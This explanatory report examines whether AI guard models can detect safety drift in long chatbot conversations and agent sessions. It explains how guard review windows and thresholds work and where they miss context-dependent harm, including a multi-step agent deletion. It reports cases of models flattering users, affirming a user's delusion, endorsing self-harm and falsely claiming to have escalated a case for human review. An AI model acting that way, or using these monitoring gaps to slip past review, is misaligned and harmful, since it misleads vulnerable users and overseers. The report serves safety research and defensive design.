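# Can a guard model catch behaviour that appears only after long contexts?

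## What guard models do and how their detection is measured

A guard model is a language model that labels the inputs or outputs of another model as safe or unsafe under a written policy. The other model, called the primary model, talks to users or carries out tasks. Meta's *Llama Guard* (2023) set the pattern of further training an existing general-purpose language model on labelled examples and having it answer one fixed question about a piece of text. Guard models tend to be small because they run on so many messages. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison Artificial Analysis made in partnership with NVIDIA, calls the guard a "tax on every request" because it adds delay and cost but no feature that users asked for.

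Developers have built and tested guard models mainly on short exchanges. Primary models now handle conversations of hundreds of messages and tasks that run for hours, and they may behave differently late in a run than at the start. A guard model's ability to catch this change depends partly on the guard model itself and partly on what its operator, the company or person running the system, gives it to read.

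### Tokens, turns and context

Before a language model processes text, software cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. In English a token averages roughly three quarters of a word. A turn is one message from one side of a conversation. The context is all the text a model receives when it produces its next output: the operator's instructions, the earlier turns, any documents, and the results of tools such as a web search. A chat model by itself keeps no other memory of a conversation. For each new reply the surrounding program supplies the earlier text again with the newest message at the end, so the context grows turn by turn while the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, stay the same. (Some products summarise or drop old turns to save room.)

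At three-quarters of a word per token, six messages of 100 words each come to about 800 tokens. A conversation of 300 messages at 150 words each comes to 45,000 words, or 60,000 tokens, which is the length of a short novel. An agent is a model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop. Agents fill their contexts faster because every file they open and every error log they produce goes into the context. A session can reach several hundred thousand tokens, much of it text that no person will ever read.

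### One guard call, step by step

A guard model needs a policy to apply, and some models have one built in. According to Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard* page, Llama Guard 3 uses 14 hazard categories, ranging from violent crimes to code interpreter abuse. Other models apply whatever rules the operator writes. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends that such a policy include an instruction, definitions of key terms, criteria for what does and does not violate the rule, and a few short examples close to the boundary. OpenAI reports reasonable results with policies of about 10,000 tokens, but its early tests suggest that 400 to 600 tokens works best, and each additional policy in the same call slightly reduces accuracy.

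The text under review comes next. The operator's program selects what to copy into the call, such as a single reply, the reply with the question before it, or a longer stretch of the conversation. The copied text is the review window, and the guard model has no access to anything outside it.

The program puts the policy and the text into a prompt template, a fixed form with slots. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) includes its full template. It opens with the task, defines the possible labels, lists the categories of harm, encloses the conversation between two markers, and closes with an instruction to assess only the assistant's last response and to answer in a set format. The guard model can draw on earlier turns, but it judges only whether the latest reply is unsafe. This matters when behaviour changes slowly, because nothing in such a template instructs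 the model to compare reply 150 with reply 5.

A guard model's output is short. Llama Guard 3 outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories. An operator can have gpt-oss-safeguard return a single digit, or a small record with the rule number and a sentence of justification. Other classifiers return a score. In an example from Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* documentation, a harmless prompt scores 0.001 and one that begins by telling the model to ignore its previous instructions scores 1.000.

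To turn a score into a decision, an operator sets a threshold and treats text that scores above it as unsafe. For guard models that return only a label, the threshold is in effect fixed during training. Qwen3Guard leaves operators part of the choice by adding a middle label, "controversial", which counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. To apply this label to the training data, Zhao and colleagues trained pairs of models on different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, so that one leaned strict and the other lenient, and marked items as controversial when the two disagreed.

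Ordinary code then acts on the guard model's label. It can block the reply, have the primary model write another, log the case, or queue it for human review. OpenAI advises operators to provide a path to manual review for ambiguous cases. The code also has to handle verdicts it cannot read. The software described on Mozilla.ai's *gpt-oss-safeguard* page treats these as failed checks, so that a formatting error does not let content through.

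### What the guard reads, and when

In input review, the guard model reads what goes into the primary model, usually the user's message. In output review, it reads what the primary model wrote. The two reviews can give different verdicts on the same exchange, and often should. In an example from the model card for Qwen3Guard, a guard model from Alibaba's Qwen team, a user asks how to make a bomb and the assistant declines. Qwen3Guard labels the question unsafe, in the category violent, but labels the reply safe and marks it as a refusal.

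Input review can block a bad request before the primary model runs, which saves the cost of running it. Output review catches the harmful answer to an innocent-looking request, as Artificial Analysis points out. Output review matters more for behaviour that appears only after a long context, because every user message may be harmless, leaving input review nothing to detect. A single call can cover both reviews. NVIDIA's Nemotron guard, for example, returns one line for the user's message and another for the response.

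Most guard models judge a finished reply, so the operator must either hold the reply back until the guard has judged it or let the user read it first. A streaming guard judges the reply while the primary model is still writing. Qwen3Guard comes in both versions. The streaming version adds small classifiers to the last layer of the network and labels every token. To avoid false alarms, Zhao and colleagues count a flag only when two tokens in a row are labelled unsafe or controversial. After one such flag, the whole reply counts as flagged. *NExT-Guard* (2026) applies the same rule when it compares streaming guards, classifying an example as unsafe if the guard triggers at any point.

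An operator could also imitate streaming with an ordinary guard model by resubmitting the growing reply after every 32 tokens. Zhao and colleagues simulated this to measure the computation required, which rises steeply as the reply gets longer. For a reply of 3,200 tokens, the guard would make 100 passes and read about 160,000 tokens, whereas the streaming version reads each token once.

A streaming guard gives up some accuracy for speed because it has to judge unfinished sentences. Zhao and colleagues found an average loss of around two points on their benchmarks and warn of more errors on ambiguous phrases early in a reply. They also measured how quickly the guard flags unsafe content. Human annotators marked the first unsafe sentence in 813 replies, and the guard's first flag fell within that sentence in nearly 86 percent of cases. Detection was harder in reasoning text, the working that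 some models write before they answer. On 569 samples that included it, the guard flagged the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens about 67 percent of the time.

An early flag lets the system repair a reply as well as block it. Zhao and colleagues connected the streaming guard to a program that holds back 40 tokens at a time. If the guard flags the text, the program rolls it back and has the primary model try again, up to five times. With a small Qwen model answering without reasoning text, the share of safe replies rose from 47.5 to 85.7 percent, as judged by a larger Qwen model. Users waited for an average of 70 extra tokens.

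### The main families and their input lengths

Four families of openly available guard models come up throughout the research on this question. Developers measure their size in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. For comparison, the largest primary models probably have hundreds of billions of parameters or more.

Meta's Llama Guard is the oldest of these guard models. Version 3 comes in text models of 1 and 8 billion parameters. Version 4 has 12 billion and also accepts images, according to NVIDIA's *llama-guard-4-12b* page. Qwen3Guard comes in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters and covers 119 languages and dialects. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is much larger, at 20 and 120 billion parameters. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes it as a reasoning model, which works through the operator's policy in writing before it gives a label. NVIDIA's Nemotron guards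 include a 4-billion-parameter model for text and images, built on Google's Gemma 3, and another of the same size that accepts a custom policy.

Their stated input lengths vary widely. NVIDIA's model cards for *nemotron-3.5-content-safety* and the custom-policy model, *nemotron-content-safety-reasoning-4b*, both give a maximum context of 128,000 tokens. The sample commands on Qwen's card set Qwen3Guard's context length to 32,768 tokens. Llama Prompt Guard 2 has a window of 512 tokens, and Meta advises operators to split longer prompts into segments and scan them in parallel.

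The 300-message conversation of 60,000 tokens fits in a Nemotron guard's context window but exceeds Qwen3Guard's as Qwen's commands configure it. An agent session of 400,000 tokens fits in neither. For long sessions, the operator therefore has to choose a review window, deliberately or by default. Even when the whole conversation fits, a guard model may detect less in a long input than in a short one.

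### Recall, false positives and the threshold

Two numbers describe how well a guard model detects unsafe content. Recall is the share of unsafe items that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of safe items that it flags. In the example below, a guard model gives each of 100 replies, 20 unsafe and 80 safe, a score between 0 and 1. The figures are invented, but the pattern is typical.

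| Threshold | Unsafe replies flagged (of 20) | Safe replies flagged (of 80) | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 19 | 24 | 95% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 8 | 80% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 11 | 2 | 55% | 2.5% |

All three rows describe the same guard model at different thresholds. A recall figure means little without the false-positive rate, because a program that flagged everything would have a recall of 100 percent. Artificial Analysis instead reports specificity, the share of safe items allowed through, which is 100 percent minus the false-positive rate. Many benchmarks also give an F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct. At a threshold of 0.5, the guard in the table raises 24 flags and 16 are correct, a precision of 67 percent. Precision would be lower in most real traffic, where fewer than one in five items are unsafe.

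The right threshold depends on whether missed detections or false alarms do more harm. Artificial Analysis suggests favouring recall for clinical tools and child safety, and fewer false alarms for consumer chat. False alarms add up in long conversations. A 300-message conversation contains 150 replies from the primary model, and a guard that checks each reply with a false-positive rate of 10 percent will raise about 15 flags even if all of them are harmless. Some operators check content in stages. OpenAI first runs small classifiers tuned for high recall to pick out content relevant to its priority risks, then passes that content to its slower reasoning guard.

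Both numbers depend on the material being checked as well as on the guard model. NVIDIA ran its Nemotron guard on sets of ordinary image-and-text questions that the company assumed were all safe. The guard wrongly flagged 5.8 percent of the 5,188 items in a set of scanned documents, but only 0.1 percent of a set of diagrams. Moving a guard from short chats to long agent sessions also changes the material, so an operator has no reason to expect the old numbers to hold.

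### Recognising, in time, and acting

Recall measures only how much of the unsafe text a guard model flags. Catching a behaviour in practice also requires the flag to arrive in time and something to act on it.

Whether a guard model catches a behaviour depends on its policy as much as on the model. Qwen3Guard's nine categories include violence, self-harm and the exposure of personal data, but none covers an assistant that has gradually begun to agree with everything the user says, or that has stopped following its operator's instructions. A guard model can apply such a policy perfectly and still not flag these changes, because the policy doesn't prohibit them. An operator who worries about them has to write a rule for them, which requires a guard that accepts custom policies.

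Whether a flag comes in time depends on the harm. A dangerous instruction in a chat does its damage when the user reads it. An agent's mistake takes effect when the tool call runs, so a flag raised a second after the agent deletes a database is too late to prevent the deletion. Slower harms leave more time to intervene. If an assistant feeds a user's delusion over 200 turns, a flag at turn 60 is late for some purposes but still early enough to change how the conversation ends.

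A guard model flags unsafe replies, but the operator's system has to act on the flags. The benchmark score is the same whether a flag stops the reply at once, waits in a review queue with a two-day backlog, or goes to a log that nobody opens. If a guard model flags 80 percent of unsafe replies, 90 percent of those flags arrive before the harm, and the operator's system acts on 90 percent of the flags that arrive in time, then the system as a whole stops about 65 percent of unsafe replies, while the published recall is still 80 percent.

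## How a model's behaviour changes over a long context

Context drift is a change in the primary model's behaviour that comes with the length or accumulated content of its context, while its weights stay the same. A model may answer a request differently because 100,000 tokens of unrelated text surround it, or because of what the earlier text contains, such as things the user has confided or the model's own mistakes. Real conversations mix the effects of length and content, but experiments can partly separate them.

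### What OpenAI has reported

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* on 26 August 2025, after cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. The company wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT correctly points to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but after many messages gives an answer that goes against the safeguards. OpenAI can see real conversations and had little to gain from admitting the problem, so there is good reason to believe it existed. The company did not report how often the safeguards fail or at what conversation length failures begin.

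Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave a first figure, estimating that the company's latest models maintained over 95 percent reliability in longer conversations. OpenAI tested them on a new set of long conversations, based on real-world scenarios and selected because models were likely to fail on them. On a separate set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, automated scoring rated the updated GPT-5 as 91 percent compliant with the desired behaviour, compared with 77 percent for the previous version. OpenAI chose and scored the conversations itself, and it warns that error rates on such deliberately hard sets do not represent ordinary traffic.

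In May 2026 the company reported a further gain, in OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). Safe responses in long single conversations had improved by 50 percent in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent in cases of harm to others. OpenAI gave no starting rates, and a 50 percent improvement could mean a rise from 40 to 60 percent or from 60 to 90. The May test also measured a different skill. It checked whether the model noticed that earlier messages had changed the meaning of a later request that looked ordinary by itself. (The same update introduced safety summaries, short notes that carry warnings from one conversation into another.)

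### Refusals in a padded context

A researcher can isolate the effect of length by keeping a request the same and surrounding it with filler. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues did this in *When Refusals Fail* (2025) with AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks, such as fraud or disinformation, for agents with simulated tools. They used the easiest version of 44 tasks, which includes a hint about the first tool and step-by-step instructions, so that any failure would come from the padding rather than the task. They also ran harmless tasks for comparison.

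The padding ranged from 1,000 to 200,000 tokens and went either before or after the task description. It consisted of random tokens, passages of fiction, Wikipedia articles related to the task, or descriptions of other tasks. A language model judged whether the agent had refused, and the agent's progress on the task was scored with a rubric.

Random padding after the task affected refusal rates differently in each model. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, refused about 5 percent of harmful tasks without padding and nearly 40 percent with 200,000 tokens of it. xAI's Grok 4 Fast started at about 80 percent and fell, but it is unclear how far, because the final rate is about 10 percent in the paper's abstract and half the starting rate in its results section. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often up to 50,000 tokens, then more often near the limit of its context window. GPT-5's refusal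 rate stayed very high throughout.

As Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell, the model also became less able to complete tasks. Its scores on both harmless and harmful tasks dropped severely between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, and its score on harmless tasks reached zero at 200,000. A guard model would therefore have less harmful behaviour to stop than the lower refusal rate suggests, because an agent that doesn't refuse to commit fraud may still fail to do it. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80 to 40 percent. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggers some of the added refusals. If so, a higher refusal rate would not mean a safer model. They also found a small share of delayed refusals, where the agent had already started the task and may have called tools before it stopped.

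So length alone can change safety behaviour, and the direction of the change depends on the model. But the padding was unlike a real session, which would consist mostly of the agent's own work and tool results.

### Documents that bear on the request

Unlike filler, the documents that users paste into a chat are often related to the harm in question. For *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), annotators collected web documents on subjects such as fraud, self-harm and hate speech and wrote instructions likely to draw an unsafe answer. The benchmark has 1,543 cases with an average context of 5,424 words, or roughly 7,200 tokens. Sixteen models answered each instruction alone and then with its document, once with the instruction before the document and once after it. Three cooperating GPT-4o mini instances judged the answers and were right on 92 percent of a 500-item test set.

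All sixteen models were less safe with the document than with the instruction alone. But the comparison exaggerates the difference, because a long case counted as safe only if the model answered safely in both positions. If length had no effect and failures in the two positions were independent, a model that was safe 70 percent of the time would score 49 percent on the long cases. The last column below corrects for this by squaring each model's rate for the instruction alone.

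| Model | Safe, instruction alone | Safe, with document in both positions | Expected from the scoring rule alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3.5-haiku | 89.9% | 77.7% | 80.8% |
| Claude-3.5-sonnet | 94.0% | 76.8% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% | 54.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 72.2% | 31.3% | 52.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 74.2% | 13.4% | 55.1% |

The scoring rule could explain most of the loss for Claude-3.5-haiku, but only about a third of it for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B ranked second among the eight open models on the short instructions but seventh on the long ones, so scoring well on short prompts doesn't guarantee scoring well on long ones. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may lose less.

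Two follow-up experiments tested the effects of content and length separately. In the first, Lu, Cheng and colleagues paired 400 instructions with contexts of equal length made of random words, an unrelated document or the original related document. All four models tested were least safe with the related document. In the second, the researchers cut long documents down to their most relevant paragraphs and varied how many they kept. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe within the first 500 words and changed little after that, while two Llama models kept becoming less safe as the context grew past 8,000 words.

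### Does drift keep growing?

Tests with padding or documents cover a single request, but drift in a conversation can build over many turns. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) report experiments suggesting that this drift levels off. They contrast this with what they call the prevailing intuition, that drift accumulates without limit because models have limited memory, lose information and compound their errors.

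Researchers gave a test model and a reference model, GPT-4.1, the same conversation and compared their predictions for the next tokens at each turn. They measured the difference using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the probabilities differ. In one task, the test model had to keep rewriting a passage as three bullet points in a formal academic tone, in 100 to 200 words. Over eight turns, new messages asked instead for a more conversational style or a personal anecdote. In the other task, the test model played a customer with a fixed goal in simulated retail and airline conversations of about ten turns.

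Without reminders of the goal, the divergence fluctuated within a band and did not climb steadily. Reminders at turns 4 and 7 of the customer conversations lowered the average divergence by 6 to 12 percent for three open models. A separate model rated how well the replies matched the customer's goal and profile, and its average scores rose from 2.7–2.9 out of 5 to 3.3–3.4 with the reminders.

To describe the levelling-off, Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line to the turn-by-turn changes:

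change in divergence = *a* + *b* × current divergence

If *b* is negative, the divergence tends to fall when it is high and rise when it is low, so it settles around −*a*/*b*, where the expected change is zero. For Llama-3.1-8B without reminders, *a* was 29.2 and *b* was −1.43, which gives a level of about 20.4. Reminders lowered this level to 17.6. For the larger Llama-3.1-70B, the fitted level rose slightly with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7, even though the model's average divergence in the customer conversations fell.

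The fit is weaker evidence of a stable level than it may seem, because unrelated random values around a fixed average also give a slope of about −1, as do random values with a slow upward trend. Three of the six fitted slopes lie within 0.05 of −1. Over eight or ten turns, such slopes can't distinguish a stable level from a slow rise, which could add up to much more over a conversation of 300 messages. Even if the level is stable, the model can have settled into harmful behaviour. Dongre and colleagues leave safety-critical settings to future work. The reminders are the more useful result for operators, because they suggest that at least part of the drift is reversible.

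### Instructions become a smaller share of the context

One proposed cause of drift is that the operator's instructions stay the same length while the rest of the context grows. Instructions of 500 tokens make up half of a 1,000-token context but less than 1 percent of a 60,000-token one. The share matters because of attention, the operation a language model uses to draw on earlier text. For each new token, the network assigns weights to the tokens before it. In the standard design these weights add up to one, so a longer context divides the same total among more tokens.

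Li and colleagues (2024) studied the effect in models that an operator had told to play a character. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), they found significant drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) summarises the explanation as "attention decay," a fall in the model's attention to the instructions at the start of the conversation.

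Several of the experiments above fit this account. Reminders, which repeat the instructions near the end of the context, mostly reduced drift. In the AgentHarm experiments, padding after the task description did more damage than padding before it, and Hadeliya and colleagues suggest this is because of the distance between the instruction and the work. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports a related effect on a simple counter that a model writes down and reads back at every step. Inserted blocks of text disrupted the counter far more than the processing within each step, so the model mainly lost track of what it had to carry forward.

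The share of the context cannot be the whole explanation, because related documents made models less safe than random words of the same length did. It also fits poorly with OpenAI's statement about safety training, because that training is in the model's weights, which do not change as the conversation grows. Something in the context has to make the trained behaviour less likely to appear.

### The model continues the pattern of its own replies

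The model's own earlier replies may be one cause of the change. Language models learn by predicting how a text continues, and a transcript full of mistakes most plausibly continues with another mistake. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) call this tendency to make further mistakes "self-conditioning" in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*.

One test used a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list of common five-letter words, each with a number attached. At every turn it gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

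Some decline is unavoidable when small errors add up. A model that is right 99 percent of the time at each turn will complete only 37 percent of 100-turn runs without an error. But per-turn accuracy also fell. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, set the share that were wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100.

Even when the history contained no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone reduced it. Larger models lost less accuracy this way, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. Errors in the history reduced accuracy further, and more errors caused a larger drop. Increasing model size did not prevent this second drop.

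Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before answering each step kept a stable accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right rather than merely continue the text, or that each turn may start fresh because the program removes old reasoning from the context. Removing old turns also helped models that did not reason. Telling models to check their earlier answers did not fully stop earlier mistakes from lowering accuracy, partly because the checks filled up the context and contained errors.

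The result is only suggestive for safety, because it concerns wrong sums, not harmful replies. The same tendency could make a model that has given in to a user once more likely to give in again, but the experiment did not test this. Evidence from more realistic agents is rough. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures on three agent benchmarks and estimated that about 20, 33 and 48 percent, respectively, resembled self-conditioning.

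An agent's mistakes also have consequences outside the transcript. If an agent deletes the wrong file, the mistake stays in its context and the file is gone. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the evidence for self-conditioning comes from invented histories with no such environment, so the effect of having an error in context remains hard to separate from the effects of the error itself. The paper concludes that removing errors from the history, the obvious remedy, does harm when their consequences remain, since the agent then doesn't know that the file is missing.

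In self-conditioning, each error makes the next one more likely, which is the kind of feedback that unlimited drift would require. If the Qwen3 result holds more widely, models that reason before they answer are much less prone to self-conditioning.

### The model's character shifts

Post-training teaches a language model to play one character, the helpful assistant, but the model can still play many others. On this account, drift is a gradual change of character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues looked for this change inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

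The researchers had each model answer the same questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes text. They then subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for the model's ordinary answers. They call the resulting direction in activation space the Assistant Axis. A new reply's position along this axis measures how close the model is to its usual character.

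Next they had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The subject mattered more than the number of turns. The models stayed within their normal range in coding and writing help, but all three moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, whichever model played the user.

A shift away from the assistant end of the axis makes harmful replies more likely, though it isn't harmful in itself. The researchers moved Qwen to different positions on the axis by giving it a role in the first turn, then made a harmful request in the second. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. When the first reply was close to the assistant end, the second was very rarely harmful.

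In one conversation, a simulated user tells Qwen that it is becoming conscious, and Qwen hedges at first. Many messages later, the user mentions that relatives are worried, and Qwen replies that the user is not losing touch with reality and calls the user a pioneer. In another, Llama answers a distressed user cautiously at first but eventually endorses the user's wish to leave the world behind. When the researchers replayed such conversations while holding the activations within the normal range, the harmful replies disappeared, which suggests that the shift in activations helps cause them.

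Earlier drift had little effect on later replies. The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 percent of the change from the previous reply. A model that had drifted could also return. In one conversation, Qwen first played a broker of inside information and gave unethical advice. After a series of ordinary practical questions, it moved back into its normal range and then refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs.

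This favours the view that drift has limits, at least for character. However, a user who receives an affirming reply may keep the drift going by writing a more intense message next. Simulated users may not escalate the way real people do, and Lu, Gallagher and colleagues call for a study with human participants. None of the three models they tested was a frontier model, and none wrote out its reasoning before answering.

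### How the harm appears in the text

Whatever causes the drift, an ordinary guard model receives only text. Whether it can detect a harm therefore depends on how much of the conversation a reader would need to recognise that harm.

Some harm is visible in a single output. Suppose a user asks at turn 2 for an email that impersonates a bank to collect passwords, and the model refuses. At turn 140, after hours of friendly work on other things, the user asks again and the model writes the email. The long context may explain why the model complied, but a reader can recognise the fraud from the email alone.

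Other harm can be recognised only by reading the earlier turns. For example, a man writes over 30 messages that his former partner has a court order against him, that he has found her new address and that she will regret leaving. He then asks whether he should drive over tonight or wait for the weekend, and the model replies, "Yes, go tonight." The same reply would be fine for someone choosing when to see a film. OpenAI's May 2026 evaluation was about conversations like this, in which earlier messages change the meaning of a later request.

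Harm is hardest to notice when it is visible only as a trend. Suppose a user shares a novel with the model, one chapter per turn, and asks for an honest opinion. At turn 5 the model calls the writing promising and lists four problems. At turn 40 it calls the writing strong and mentions one problem. By turn 80 it calls every chapter exceptional, although the writing hasn't improved, and the user is thinking of leaving a job to write full time. Each reply is only slightly more positive than the one before, so a reader who compared turn 80 with turn 79 would find almost nothing to object to.

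## The case for reviewing each output on its own

If a long context changes how the primary model behaves, an operator can respond by keeping that context away from the guard model. The operator's program copies only the newest reply into the guard call, and the guard model judges it as if the conversation had just begun. The argument for this design has three premises:

1. The accumulated context causes the drift.
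2. A guard model that receives only the latest output never meets that context.
3. A reader can recognise the drifted output as unsafe from the output alone.

If all three hold, the guard model should flag the same bad reply as readily at turn 150 as at turn 1.

The first premise is close to true by definition, since the primary model's weights don't change during a conversation. It doesn't matter here whether the behaviour comes mostly from length, subject matter or the model's own earlier mistakes, because a guard model that doesn't see the context is exposed to none of them.

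The second premise is nearly true by construction, but a reply can include some of its context. For example, late in a session an agent may write that a deletion is safe because the user approved it earlier, which exposes the guard model to the agent's reasoning even though it reads only that reply.

Even if every premise holds, the guard model catches an unsafe reply only as often as it would catch the same text in a short chat. If its recall on short inputs is 80 percent, it misses a fifth of the unsafe replies.

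### What the operator gains

A single reply is short even in a long conversation, so it resembles the exchanges that developers use to train and test guard models. Published detection figures therefore come from text roughly like the text the guard would review. Guard models also tend to detect more when they receive only the unsafe passage.

The design is cheap as well. Take a conversation of 300 messages at 200 tokens each, half of them from the primary model, and a policy of 500 tokens that goes into every guard call. Checking each reply alone means reading 150 × 700 = 105,000 tokens. A guard model that reread the whole conversation after every reply would read about 4.6 million, or 44 times as many. (Software can reuse part of the computation for text that hasn't changed, so the difference in cost is smaller than that.)

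Reviewing each output on its own takes little enough compute that an operator can check every reply before the user sees it. Each flag also identifies a single reply, which a human reviewer can read in a few seconds without reading the rest of someone's private conversation.

### Where the output alone is not enough

The third premise holds for the phishing email that a model refuses to write at turn 2 but writes at turn 140. A guard model that has not read the friendly conversation in between is well placed to flag the email.

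Reviewing each output on its own can't reliably catch harm that depends on earlier messages. Suppose a man describes threats against a former partner and gets the reply, "Yes, go tonight." A guard model that reads only this reply has to give it the same label in every conversation where it appears. If the reply is harmful in one conversation out of 1,000, flagging it raises 999 false alarms for each correct flag, and not flagging it misses every harmful case. A more capable guard model would have the same problem, because the earlier messages aren't in its input.

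Agents create the same problem when they spread an action over several steps. An agent might write a script that deletes a shared folder, then run it by name 40 steps later with a one-line command that looks harmless.

The premise also fails for the novelist whose chapters receive steadily warmer praise. The reply at turn 80 could be an honest opinion of an exceptional book, and only the earlier replies give a reason to doubt it. Morrin et al. (2026) similarly describe mental health risk in chatbot use as developing over time.

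### Adding turns and counting flags

Defenders of the design can answer that the review window can extend beyond a single reply. If the operator adds the last few turns, the guard model will probably read some of the man's threats along with the advice to go tonight. This works when the revealing message is recent, but if he mentioned the court order at turn 3 and asks his question at turn 90, a six-turn window leaves out the court order.

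Each added turn also weakens the second premise, and the most recent turns may matter most. In experiments by Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, the user's latest message explained more than half of the variation in how far the next reply was from the model's usual character. This result does not show whether the same message would sway a guard model that only has to label it.

Some designs judge each message with the full preceding dialogue. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) proposes an evaluator of this kind, which looks for signs that a user is forming a one-sided emotional bond with a chatbot. It needs the dialogue because those signs depend on context. It still gives a verdict on every turn, but it loses the benefit of judging each message without having seen the earlier ones.

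When harm appears only as a trend, defenders can keep the guard model's window small and use ordinary code to count its flags. Suppose a guard model with a rule against uncritical praise flags 20 percent of replies in ordinary conversations and 60 percent in drifted ones. A single flag is weak evidence, but over 20 replies the expected number of flags is 4 in an ordinary conversation and 12 in a drifted one. If the labels were independent, an operator who acted on nine or more flags would catch about 94 percent of drifted conversations and wrongly act on about 1 percent of ordinary ones.

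In practice the labels are not independent. A cheerful user with good work to show may trigger one false alarm after another, so the real error rates would be worse. Counting flags is also slow, since the harm may be well under way by the ninth flag. And it works only if the individual replies show some trace of the problem, which a reply like "Yes, go tonight" does not.

### Allan Brooks's conversation

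A real case suggests that gradual harm can leave such traces. In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, that he had made a mathematical discovery and that the fate of the world depended on him. The conversation ran to more than a million words over 300 hours. Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* that Brooks had no history of mental illness and stopped believing this after about three weeks, with help from Google's chatbot Gemini. Gemini was in some sense a fresh reader, but it was also a different model, so we can't tell from this case which of the two made the difference.

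Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission and published the results that October in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). He used classifiers that OpenAI had released as part of its research with MIT. According to Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, the classifiers labelled more than 85 percent of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90 percent as affirming his "uniqueness". Landymore doesn't say how many messages Adler classified.

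These classifiers are written instructions to a language model. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which has 25 classifiers. Five check a whole conversation for broad themes such as loneliness or dependence. The other twenty check for a specific cue in one user message, one assistant message or one exchange. For example, the language model judges whether the assistant's message uses a pet name such as "honey" and answers yes, no or unsure. The prompt can include earlier messages as context, but the label applies only to the last message. The percentages for Brooks are therefore shares of single replies, though the language model may have read earlier messages when labelling each reply.

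Phang and colleagues checked each classifier's labels against a small set of internal examples. They present the results as descriptive statistics about how people use ChatGPT and don't claim high precision for individual conversations. They also warn of a bias towards false positives in long conversations, because they count a conversation as positive if any message in it is. The share of messages classified as positive doesn't have that bias.

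Ordinary labelling errors affect the measured share, but they would have to be very large to change the conclusion. Suppose the classifier caught every reply that showed unwavering agreement but also wrongly flagged half of the others. If it flagged 85 percent of all replies, the true share would still be about 70 percent.

A bigger problem is that nobody can tell how unusual 85 percent is without the rate for ordinary conversations. Phang and colleagues found that some cues are far more common than others in everyday use, and a chatbot helping with spreadsheets may agree with its user most of the time too. Two overall percentages also can't show whether ChatGPT became more agreeable as the conversation got longer. If it agreed with Brooks just as readily on the first day, the classifiers detected a general habit of the model, not context drift.

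The Brooks case still supports reviewing each output on its own. His delusion took weeks to build, yet a tool that labels one message at a time flagged most of what ChatGPT wrote to him. It could do so because it had a rule about agreement with the user, which the usual lists of hazards lack.

Some of the wrong replies could be caught with even less context. When Brooks finally asked ChatGPT to report itself, it told him that it had escalated the conversation and that "multiple critical flags" had gone to OpenAI for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot do this. One line in a guard model's policy saying that the assistant cannot contact its developer would be enough for the guard to recognise these messages as false.

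But Adler ran the classifiers months after the harm. According to Landymore, OpenAI had not announced that it was using them on live conversations. Adler told Nolan that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop." Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support team several times about what had happened to him, but the team's first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the model responds to people in distress.

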